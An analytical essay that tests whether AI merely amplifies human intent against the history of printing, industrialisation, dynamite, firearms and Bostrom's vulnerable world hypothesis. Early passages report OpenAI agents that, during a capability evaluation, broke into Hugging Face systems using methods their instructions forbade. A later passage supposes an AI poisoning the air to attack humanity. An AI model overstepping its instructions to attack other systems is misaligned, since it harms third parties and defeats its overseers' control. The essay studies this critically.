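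People wrote the impossible tasks, rewarded the shortcuts and didn't act on the warnings. That makes OpenAI responsible, and Klonick's remedies look right, but it doesn't make the attack a human aim that AI amplified. If a dog bites a visitor because its owner left the gate open, the owner may have to pay, even though the owner didn't intend the bite. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive believes OpenAI had "no malicious intent". OpenAI wanted a measurement, and its instructions forbade the methods the agents used. Poor containment let the agents reach Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of them attacked it.

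The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) likens the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, which a Cornell student wrote to gauge the size of the early internet. A bug made the worm spread out of control to about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The worm followed its code, which contained the student's mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents worked out steps that no programmer had written. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, would call the worm a pure malfunction, as opposed to misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what people intended. They expect pure malfunctions to continue even if researchers solve misalignment.

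The reply that such behaviour results from human error is strongest for ordinary products. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. These are early figures from a company with an interest in the answer, but they suggest that better design can make such behaviour much rarer. It may still not be rare enough, because if the rate falls to a hundredth while the number of agents rises a hundredfold, the expected number of incidents stays the same.

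Counting only the people who have both the skill and the wish to cause a disaster understates how vulnerable civilisation is, because it leaves out harm that begins with an innocent request.

### When institutions need people less

People could also lose control without a break-in like the one Hugging Face noticed, while every AI system does just what its owner asks. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the observation that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well, though far from perfectly. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The institutions also can't function without people's work, thought and consent, which forces them to take people's needs into account. The importance of this dependence is easy to miss because no society has ever been without it.

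Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people earn that money by working. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the American economy, and labour has received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If AI replaces most workers, wages shrink and companies have less reason to make what those workers want. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that does not. Companies already face this pressure to take people out of decisions wherever AI alone does better than a person using it.

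Culture has depended on people to pass it on. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep spreading harmful ideas even after the people who held them are gone. They could also make such ideas more persuasive faster than people learn to resist them.

Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and citizens have used this dependence to win rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded mainly by oil need their citizens less and often respond to them less. A government that was funded by taxes from AI companies and kept order with automated police would need its citizens even less.

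The losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and changing public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. None of this requires a plot by AI systems or their owners. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in where society is going. In the worst, they cannot afford food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent, which would make it a civilisational catastrophe even without a single dramatic event.

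One objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, and could tax the profits and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens who live on state payments depend entirely on the state, while the state no longer depends on them. This is a good argument that citizens would lose bargaining power, but it doesn't show that the outcome is likely. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. However, unlike the state Kulveit and colleagues describe, Norway still needs its citizens to do nearly everything else.

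Whether AI will replace people so completely is a separate question. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as something like a separate species. They recommend resilience against catastrophic risks and warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. If people remain necessary for slow steps such as code review, they keep some of their bargaining power, at least until AI takes over those steps too.

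### When is AI an amplifier?

Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helpful augmentation and harmful displacement as an open research question. One test is to change what the person contributes and see how the result changes. An AI that amplifies someone's abilities should adjust its behaviour when they change the goal or forbid a step, and the result should get much worse if they leave.

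A tool that finishes a programmer's line of code meets both conditions. An AI system that reads scans better alone than with a doctor may follow the hospital's instructions perfectly, but it replaces the doctor's judgement. OpenAI's agents in July were not amplifiers, because they kept doing what their instructions had ruled out. An agent that runs a business to meet its owner's target is harder to classify. It is an amplifier only while the owner understands its actions well enough to object and can stop it before it does damage.

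The same model can extend human intent in one setting and act outside it in another. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the unauthorised exchange the longer they were allowed to work. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, which limits how far it can stray from what its user wanted. "Amplifier" is therefore a fairly accurate word for a chatbot answering one question, but much less so for an agent with several days, wide access to other computers and a score to reach.

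## What did the printing press do to European societies?

A printing press is a purer amplifier than any AI agent because it only copies the text the printer sets. Johannes Gutenberg opened the first European workshop to print with movable metal type in Mainz, in western Germany, around 1450. People who want to reassure others about AI often point out that Europe came out of the change richer and better informed, while those who want to warn them point to the two centuries of religious war and persecution that came first.

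### The price of a copy

Before 1450, one man needed about a year to copy a Bible by hand, according to Boston University's *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024), and a second copy took another year. A printer did much of the work once, when setting the type, however many copies he printed. Suppose setting a long book took 600 working days and printing each copy took one more. The average would be 61 days per copy for ten copies, but three days per copy for 300. The press therefore helped most with texts that had many buyers.

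Book prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, according to *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011). *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012) puts the fall at around 85 per cent and attributes part of it to better papermaking and oil-based ink. Estimates of output vary more. Rubin estimates that nearly eight million books were printed by 1500, perhaps more than scribes had made in the previous thousand years. *What is an Incunabulum?* (Fourie) gives about 20 million volumes for the first fifty years of printing and almost 200 million for the following century.

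Few people could afford a press. The equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, and printers had to buy paper long before they sold any books. Someone with a text to spread needed a printer who expected it to sell, or a patron who would pay. Once a text was popular, though, it could spread without its author's help, because printers in other cities set it again and sold their own copies. No copyright stopped them, and reprinting avoided the cost of transport. Books were heavy and spoiled in the damp, and sending 21 of them from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost 30 days of a skilled craftsman's wages.

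### Cities with a press

By 1500 at least 205 European cities had adopted printing. Dittmar compared them with similar cities that had not. He measured growth by population because income records for individual cities hardly exist. The early adopters grew no faster than the others between 1400 and 1500. Between 1500 and 1600 they grew about 20 percentage points more, after he allowed for size, universities, access to water and other advantages.

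Dittmar thinks the gain came largely from commercial skills. Printers sold hundreds of different manuals that taught merchants to calculate interest, profit shares and exchange rates, beginning with an arithmetic book printed at Treviso in 1478. Most of the extra growth was in ports, where such skills paid best. Toyama's law of amplification would predict this, since the ports already had the trade that the manuals helped people manage.

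Printers may simply have chosen cities that were about to boom. To deal with this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, something that affects who gets a technology but has no other influence on the result. The metal alloy for casting type was a trade secret, and the men who knew it spread out from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press early. If distance from Mainz influenced growth only through printing, any growth advantage of the nearer cities must come from their presses. Estimated this way, the growth advantage of cities with presses rises to 78 percentage points.

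### Luther's pamphlets and the wars of religion

Martin Luther published his complaints against the Church at Wittenberg in 1517. Jan Hus had attacked similar abuses in Bohemia a century earlier, before printing, and his movement stayed mostly there. Luther's supporters had pamphlets of about eight pages, which were cheap, easy to hide and short enough to read aloud to people who could not read. *Rethinking “Distance From”* (Zhao, 2023) reports that printers produced some ten million pamphlets between 1518 and 1530.

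Rubin tested whether the press made cities more likely to turn Protestant, again using distance from Mainz. He also controlled for distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where the reformer Huldrych Zwingli preached. In the 2012 version of his study, having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, and 29 points more likely by 1600. The published version, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014), gives at least 29 points for 1600. The effect may have faded because princes and armies decided more of the later conversions, and because presses had spread to many other cities by then.

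These large effects depend on the instrument. In the raw figures, cities with a press were less likely to be Protestant. Once Rubin allowed for population and political independence, the link became positive but was weak enough that it could still have been due to chance.

Zhao argues that distance is a poor instrumental variable. Neighbouring places tend to be alike, so distance from almost any point can appear to explain whatever a researcher measures. This often happened in her simulations, even when what was being studied had spread from several centres or from none. Luther's writings also travelled quickly over long distances. His theses had reached Rome by January 1518, and when several cities printed the same Luther pamphlet, those more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg printed it only about a month later on average than closer cities.

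Zhao makes the same argument about Mainz, but it seems weaker there because casting type took training, unlike reprinting a pamphlet, which anyone could do. The first known manual on casting type appeared only in 1540. Dittmar also repeated his test with distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg and found no significant effect, but some of those estimates were so imprecise that they could hardly have shown anything. *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, by Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, found that towns with public mechanical clocks were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500, presumably because they already had skilled mechanics. It also concludes that the press helped the Reformation. The direction of both effects is believable, but I would not put much weight on their exact size.

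Some printing cities also lost their early advantage because of the religious conflict. German cities that had adopted the press early grew more slowly than other German cities between 1500 and 1800. During the Thirty Years War (1618–1648), the output of German presses fell by about 80 per cent, and parts of the north-east lost as much as 30 per cent of their people. Dittmar links the war to printing, because printing had helped to create the religious division behind it. The war was also about political power. Catholic France fought on the Protestant side because it feared the Habsburg emperor more than heresy.

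### A handbook for witch-hunters

The India Forum (2025) describes the first three and a half centuries of commercial printing as "the brutal suppression of global wisdom and freedom". Its main example is the witch trials. European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about half of them. Belief in witches was much older, but the theory that they had joined a conspiracy with the devil was new. The inquisitor Heinrich Kramer set out this theory in the *Malleus Maleficarum* (*Hammer of Witches*) in 1487. He also told town magistrates how to investigate suspects, and justified torture and hearsay evidence.

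Researchers studying 553 Central European cities counted the editions of the *Malleus* and similar books printed in the previous ten years and looked at when each city held its first witch trial, if it ever did. When the number of recent editions rose from an average of 1.1 to 2.8, the odds of a first trial rose by about 30 per cent, after allowing for harvest weather, religious battles, the type of city government and trials in nearby cities. The India Forum overstates this result when it cites the research as showing a sharp rise in trials whenever new editions appeared.

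But the number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so anything else that changed across the region at the same time could produce the same pattern. Distance is a better test, because if the *Malleus* caused trials, cities close to a new edition should have been more likely to start them. The researchers found no such link. They reasonably point out that books travel easily, but the evidence that the book caused the trials is still weaker without that link. They also considered whether printers were merely meeting a demand for persecution. Local demand is an unlikely explanation, because only five of the nine cities that printed the *Malleus* held trials.

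There is more direct evidence that officials used the book. Nuremberg's city council consulted it about witchcraft charges in 1489, and Trier's authorities used it to justify and conduct trials in the 1580s. Local government also mattered. In the merchant-run cities of the Hanseatic League, the odds of a first trial were 82 per cent lower than elsewhere, although these cities were also farther from the religious fighting.

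The *Malleus* amplified Kramer's intentions, but it also gave some magistrates new ones, a possibility that Toyama's law leaves out. A tool with no aims of its own can change what thousands of people want to do by spreading one person's words.

### Did the press make knowledge reliable?

The American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case that printing transformed learning, in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Scribes added new mistakes with each copy. Printing gave scholars in different cities the same text, so they could compare it with other texts and send in corrections. In 1563 the astronomer Tycho Brahe, then a teenager, checked two sets of planetary tables against the sky and found that both gave the wrong date for when Jupiter and Saturn would appear closest together, one by about a month. Printing made such tables widely available, which made this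 kind of checking much easier.

Adrian Johns attacked this account in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). Stallybrass notes that most scholars in the field think Johns finally discredited the account. Johns argues that early printed books were no more fixed or reliable than manuscripts. Printers pirated each other's work, altered texts and made mistakes, so being printed gave a reader no particular reason to trust a page. People had to build that trust. In London the Stationers' Company, the guild of the book trade, kept a register of who could print what, and the Royal Society recorded discoveries and vouched for them.

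In 1631 the king's printers in London produced about a thousand Bibles that left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery. Eisenstein could say that an identical error in a thousand copies is easy to find and correct. Johns could reply that the correction came from the authorities, who fined the printers and had copies destroyed.

I think Johns explains the timing better. If printing itself made knowledge reliable, the benefits should have come soon after 1450. But the first scientific journals appeared only in 1665, and England's first copyright law came in 1710. These institutions still depended on printing. London printed weekly counts of deaths so that people could follow the plague, and in 1662 John Graunt used decades of them to found the statistical study of populations. Printing also spread arguments against the witch trials. The Jesuit Friedrich Spee published an attack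 on them in 1631, arguing that torture made innocent people confess, but courts in some places went on trying witches for another century.

These examples illustrate how printing could make a society sturdier, but they don't show that it generally did. Dittmar's figures measure growth, and a fast-growing city may still be vulnerable to famine or fire.

### Using printing to predict AI

James Dewar's 1998 essay for RAND, *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, drew lessons from this history for the internet. He argued that the most important effects of printing were unintended and took a long time to appear. He concluded that governments should leave the internet unregulated and experiment, because societies that had regulated the press had fallen behind those that had not. England does not fit this pattern well, since it licensed printing for most of the period up to 1695 and still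 produced the Royal Society and later the Industrial Revolution.

Yuval Noah Harari drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Nexus* (2024). He notes that the *Malleus* sold far better than Copernicus's book on the motion of the planets, and argues that science depended on institutions that looked for and corrected their own errors. He wants similar institutions for AI. A philosophy teacher writing for Religion News Service sees parallels between the false information of the witch hunts and that of today's internet.

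The delay is the part of this history most likely to apply to AI. A new technology can give people new powers long before anyone has worked out rules for using them. This can happen without anyone being foolish, since nobody in 1487 could have known what a scientific journal was for.

But courts, guilds and scholars in early modern Europe had three centuries to adjust to more or less the same machine, because printing technology changed little between 1500 and 1800. We may not have as long, because AI tools changed enough in a single year that experienced programmers went from a measured loss to a probable gain from using them. An institution that takes ten years to build could be designed for AI systems that are no longer in use when it is finished.

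A book also needs people to act on it. To kill someone with the *Malleus*, Kramer needed a magistrate to open a case, witnesses to testify and an executioner to carry out the sentence, and any of them might refuse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no such cooperation once they were running. The killing of about 45,000 people took place over three centuries, which left many chances to stop it. An AI system that helped someone release a dangerous virus might leave very few, so society could not rely on learning from the first disaster.

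### Histories that survivors write

Past survival is also limited comfort, because survival alone can't show how lucky people were. Suppose a new technology has a 1 per cent chance of destroying everyone under one theory and a 50 per cent chance under another. Anyone left to write its history will report that people survived, whichever theory was right.

This problem is small for printing, because no press could have destroyed humanity, and the Ottoman and Chinese empires would have recorded a European collapse. It is much greater for technologies that could cause a global catastrophe, because there would be no outsiders to record it.

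We also tend to choose comparisons that ended well. In the early nineteenth century, Māori tribes in New Zealand bought muskets from European traders and used them in existing feuds. The resulting wars killed perhaps 20,000 people out of a population of roughly 100,000. The killing was worst while some tribes had muskets and their neighbours did not.

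## Did industrialisation make societies safer or more dangerous?

Industrialisation is the change from hand tools and muscle power to machines that run on coal, oil or electricity. It began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century. It is a better precedent than printing for a technology that amplifies nearly every human capacity, because it multiplied what people could build, grow, carry and destroy within the same few generations.

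One reason to think industrialisation made societies safer is that people now live much longer. Life expectancy at birth in Britain was about 40 years in the early nineteenth century and is now about 81. Peacetime famine has also disappeared from fully industrialised countries. The last major one in northern or western Europe killed about 8 per cent of Finland's people in 1866–68. After that, railways and steamships could bring grain to a region where the harvest had failed, and people with industrial wages could pay for it.

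Industrial countries rarely starve, but industrial technology did not always prevent famine. Ireland lost about a million people to famine between 1845 and 1852, while Britain, the leading industrial power, governed it. The Soviet famine of 1932–33 and the Chinese famine of 1959–61, among the worst in history, killed tens of millions, largely because governments took grain from farmers to pay for rapid industrialisation.

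### How wealth protects people from disasters

Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, examined 16,412 floods, storms, droughts, heatwaves and cold spells between 1980 and 2016. Their records, from Munich Re, a company that insures insurers, rarely show exactly which area a disaster hit. Formetta and Feyen therefore drew circles of 50 to 400 kilometres around each reported centre and estimated how many people lived inside. For river and coastal floods, they counted only people on the flood plain. They then divided deaths by the number of people exposed to get a mortality rate.

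The average mortality rate from disasters fell by a factor of about 6.5 between 1980–89 and 2007–16, and the share of exposed economic output they destroyed fell by a factor of nearly five. Poorer countries improved faster, but their mortality rate in 2007–16 was still 4.4 times that of richer countries, and nine times for coastal floods and windstorms. Extra income made less difference the richer a country already was.

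When a cyclone is heading for a coast, a country with satellites and telephones can warn people two days ahead, and one with good roads and concrete shelters can move them to safety. Strong houses and sea walls protect those who stay. Afterwards, clean water prevents epidemics, and savings or insurance let families rebuild before the next storm. Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* gives a similar list and notes that billions of people have gained these basic resources over the past century.

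Some of this protection is cheap. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh, while Cyclone Sidr killed about 3,400 there in 2007. Bangladesh was still poor in 2007, but it had built shelters and trained volunteers to spread warnings. It also relied on forecasts from satellites that richer countries had launched.

The 6.5-fold fall probably overstates how much safer people became. The number of disasters in the database grew by about 17 a year, partly because of better reporting. If insurers now record small storms that they would have missed in 1980, the typical recorded storm becomes less deadly even if nobody is safer. The database also contains no deaths from drought, so it can't show what happened to famine. Total deaths showed no significant trend, because each exposed person was less likely to die but there were more recorded disasters and more people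 in their path. *One-fifth of the world's population at high risk from climate-related hazards* (Hill, Gorgulu and colleagues, 2025) reaches the estimate in its title by combining exposure with the vulnerability of individual households.

### Sixty years before wages caught up

Early industrialisation did much less for its workers. In the 1840s, life expectancy at birth in Manchester and Liverpool was below 30, well under the national figure. Allen (2009) calculates in *Engels' pause* that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

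Allen argues that the new machines made capital scarce and therefore very profitable. Its annual return rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent in the mid-nineteenth. Owners invested much of this income in more machines, buildings and railways. Once there was enough capital to use the new technology fully, wages began to rise in line with output.

Other economic historians dispute this account. Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster than output even in the early period, though Allen finds his figures unconvincing. Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Wages kept up with productivity when he measured them against the prices of what workers made, which suggests that their buying power lagged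 because the prices of what they bought rose relative to the prices of what they made. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, adds that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome given rapid population growth.

Whatever the cause, someone who entered a cotton mill in 1780 would probably have died before wages rose much. If Allen is right about why wages eventually rose, the recovery depended on the new machines needing workers. A society that replaced most of its workers with AI could not count on a similar recovery.

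### Industrial war, nuclear weapons and climate change

Industrialisation supplied armies as well as cities with steel, railways and chemicals. In *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), Audrey Kurth Cronin, an American scholar of terrorism and military technology, argues that civilian advances such as the telegraph, precision machine tools, petroleum and stable explosives had given Europe vast killing machines by 1914. No government, she argues, had worked out how to fight against them. Armies learned by trial and error during the First World War, and about nine million soldiers died. The Second World War killed more than 60 million people, most of them civilians.

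In March 1945 nearly 300 American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed about 100,000 people. Five months later one bomb dropped from a single aircraft killed a comparable number at Hiroshima. By the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them. Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests in countries far from the fighting, although scientists disagree about how severe this would be.

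Burning coal and oil made societies rich enough to build the sea walls and hospitals that reduce deaths from storms, but it also unintentionally warmed the climate, making many kinds of extreme weather more frequent or more intense. So far the protection has mostly outpaced the damage, at least measured by deaths per person exposed. Warming alone may be unlikely to end a civilisation, but it could ruin harvests in several major grain-producing regions in the same year. The usual remedy of importing food would then work much less well.

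### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Cronin calls nuclear weapons a closed technology. They are expensive and hard to build, and governments restrict access to the necessary knowledge and materials. An open technology is one that members of the public can buy, use and adapt.

Dynamite was openly available almost from the start. Alfred Nobel, who patented it in 1867, wanted a safer explosive for mining and construction. It was cheap (36 cents a pound in Oregon), simple to use, and easy to carry and hide. Nobel tried to keep control through patents, but rivals sold as many as 125 varieties, according to a reviewer in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of Cronin's book *Power to the People*. Governments hesitated to restrict a product that railways and mines relied on. Armies found dynamite too unstable for artillery and paid it little attention, so it was anarchists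 and nationalists who worked out how to make small bombs with it.

Cronin says dynamite started the first worldwide wave of modern terrorism, which killed or injured thousands of civilians. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) cites her count of 1,291 bombings and her finding that the vast majority happened within 150 miles of an explosives factory. This fits the idea that access to explosives determined where attacks took place. However, factories also stood near mines, railways and large towns, where there were more angry workers and more targets, so distance from a factory doesn't isolate the effect of access any better than distance from Mainz isolated the effect of printing.

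European governments eventually regulated explosives. Britain passed a strict law in 1883 after Irish republicans bombed London. Hammes credits such laws with reducing attacks in Europe. The United States regulated much less, and he says its bombings continued until it dealt with the social grievances behind them. The contrast suggests that regulation helped, but if social reform ended the bombings in America, it may also have helped reduce attacks in Europe.

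Stalin kept the Kalashnikov rifle, or AK-47, secret, and the Soviet Union did not supply it to North Korea during the Korean War. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, used it to win allies and as payment abroad, where roubles had no value. Factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were soon producing it, and Yugoslavia copied it without permission. The rifle was light, cheap and very reliable, so a poorly trained rebel could match a government soldier at close range.

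Rebels won 34.9 per cent of their wars against governments between 1900 and 1949 and 55 per cent after 1950. Cronin thinks the Kalashnikov was one cause among others of this rise. Colonial empires were also collapsing, and both superpowers were arming and paying rebel movements. Her claim that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people a year is harder to accept, because it comes from a 2006 newspaper article. The Global Burden of Disease project estimated that all firearms together killed about that many people in 2016, excluding deaths in war.

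Governments were much less successful at controlling rifles than dynamite, partly because they were the main suppliers of rifles. A well-made rifle also lasts for decades and can pass from one war to the next, whereas a stick of dynamite explodes only once. Deborah Avant, who reviewed the book, objects that Cronin treats states mainly as protectors and overlooks what new technology lets them do to people. Casualty figures support her objection, since bombers with dynamite killed or injured thousands over several decades, while industrial states killed tens of millions in the two world wars.

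Small groups did the most damage when they provoked states. In June 1914, a few young conspirators with pistols and bombs went to Sarajevo to kill the heir to the Austrian throne. One of them shot him, and within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were fighting a war that required far more technology than the assassination had.

### Does the balance between attack and defence change?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) plots the share of people who died in wars each year from 1400 to 2013 and finds large swings but almost no long-run trend. Armies with swords and horses in 1640 killed about as large a share of people as armies with tanks and bombers did in 1940. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s without hackers overwhelming defenders, and the cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable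 rise in biological attacks. Anyone who expects AI to favour attackers heavily should therefore explain why it would differ from these earlier technologies.

Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker also has something to defend. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to keep their own computers safe, so a tool that helps attackers gives both sides the same new problem. Defenders also spend more as the danger grows. Accurate rifles made it possible to shoot a president from half a kilometre away, but bodyguards responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. Spending more works only if an affordable defence exists and there is time to put it in place.

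Cullen O'Keefe replied two months later in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (O'Keefe 2024). He objects first that deaths in war do not measure the offence-defence balance. The balance is a relation between particular opponents over a particular territory, and deaths can rise whichever side it favours. Trenches and machine guns favoured defenders in the First World War, which helps to explain why it lasted so long and killed so many. O'Keefe suggests measuring the balance by territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago surely held less than 1 per cent. This suggests that attackers have done well over the long run, although states also grow by treaty, purchase and settlement.

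He also argues that a temporary advantage can be enough. Tribes without muskets in the 1820s were not helped by everyone having them later. An AI system that attacked humanity might not need to protect itself from its own weapons. It could, for example, poison the air, which people have to breathe and computers do not. Human attackers can have almost as little to protect, since an anarchist with a bomb had no territory to hold and often expected to die.

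O'Keefe's last point is that the worst wars have become deadlier. On Tabarrok's graph, no war before 1600 killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people worldwide, but several did in each century afterwards. A reader of his post suggested that wars have come to involve more of the world, rather than becoming deadlier for those involved. By the reader's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5 per cent of the population, but it hardly changed the world total because the rest of the world was not fighting in it. This is a fair correction, but wider wars could still leave civilisation more vulnerable, because a country that loses a twentieth of its people can recover with help from neighbours at peace, and a world war leaves fewer such neighbours.

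Formal theory also distinguishes the balance between attack and defence from the amount of harm done. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) argues that nuclear weapons favour defence, which makes sense because conquering a country that can destroy your cities is seldom worthwhile. The most destructive weapon ever built may therefore have moved the balance towards defenders. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst at some middle point, rather than when attack is easiest.

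Tabarrok's data are good evidence against the prediction that more powerful technology must steadily raise the share of people who die in war. They are weak evidence about whether industrialisation made societies safer or more dangerous overall, and weaker still about the worst war that could happen. Records from before 1800 are patchy, especially outside Europe, and a few enormous wars largely determine the result. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not show that the risk is small either. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the probability of avoiding one for 80 years would have been about 45 per cent.

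### Fewer deaths in most years, a larger worst case

Industrialisation made frequent, moderate harms rarer and the largest possible harm greater. In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, floods, hunger and disease kill 10,000 people a year, and nothing could kill everyone. After the country industrialises, these harms kill 1,000 a year. But it also acquires a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing the whole population, which adds an expected 1,000 deaths a year.

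Average yearly deaths have fallen from 10,000 to 2,000, which makes the country five times safer by that measure, but its chance of being wiped out within a century has risen from zero to about 1 per cent. Most people would accept that trade for themselves, since they are much less likely to die in any given year. The trade looks worse to anyone who also cares whether the country survives, because no number of safer years can make up for its destruction.

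The country's own statistics would be a poor guide to the danger. If the weapon had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone, the expected toll would be 11,000 deaths a year, more than before industrialisation. Yet about nine in ten such countries would get through their first century without a catastrophe, and their records would show that deaths had fallen by 90 per cent.

Disaster records like Munich Re's have the same limitation, because they can show how well people survive storms but not how likely a nuclear war is. Estimates of that risk depend on other evidence, such as false alarms, how many people can order a launch, and how long they have to decide. The worst case can also shrink. The world now has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from a peak of around 70,000 in 1986, and no country had to give up its railways, sewers or storm warnings to make those cuts. The remaining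 warheads are still enough to destroy every large city in the countries that own them.

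## Could wide access to powerful tools make a civilisation easy to destroy?

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties and partly because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Nobody chose to make these materials hard to produce, and physicists did not know they would be when they began to study the atom. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make.

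Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, finds that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal are enough to destroy a city. If Szilard explains the danger to his colleagues, he spreads the secret, but without an explanation they have little reason to stop publishing. A government could close every physics department, but students would try to guess why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass, but it could never collect every piece. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without glass or electricity, under constant police searches.

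### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mildly harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Balls can't be put back, because we can't uninvent a technology. Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

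The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Stated exactly, it holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This condition is the present world order, which has three features:

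- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and stop people reliably enough to make it almost impossible to commit a crime that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. States have no reliable way to solve problems that require them to cooperate, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

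By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people. As a share of world population, it is more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. The definition doesn't require the damage to be permanent, so the hypothesis could be true even if civilisation would eventually rebuild, as Europe did after the Black Death.

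*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a rival Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that we are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. One argument for it is that if an easy route to catastrophe existed, natural processes would have triggered it during the Earth's billions of years. Nielsen, a physicist, replies that natural processes arrange matter at random, so they can miss a rare and dangerous arrangement that someone who understands the chemistry could make deliberately. He imagines a planet with magnesium sands and a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Its inhabitants might never see a fire until a chemist with a spark and a little oxygen set the whole surface alight.

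Such examples show that a vulnerable world is possible, but they don't make it likely that we live in one. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes invention look too random. Engineers build each technology on neighbouring ones, so researchers could map the lines of work that lead towards dangerous inventions and avoid them. Bostrom allows that there might be some clue that a technology is dangerous before anyone invents it. But a good map would also be very useful to someone looking for a dangerous invention, and Bostrom warns that assessing risks can spread dangerous information.

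### Which vulnerabilities could AI create?

Bostrom calls the danger in the Szilard story a Type-1 vulnerability, or "easy nukes", in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that people in the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. A more destructive technology can create this vulnerability even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

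AI could create a Type-1 vulnerability by amplifying individuals' capacities enough for amateurs to use destructive techniques that now require experts. This could make old technologies more dangerous, even if AI invented no new weapons.

A Type-2a vulnerability, or "safe first strike", gives powerful actors the ability to devastate civilisation and an incentive to do it. During the Cold War, submarines carrying nuclear missiles were so hard to find that neither side could expect to escape retaliation. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The side that struck first would then have escaped fairly lightly, and each side's fear of the other could have started a war.

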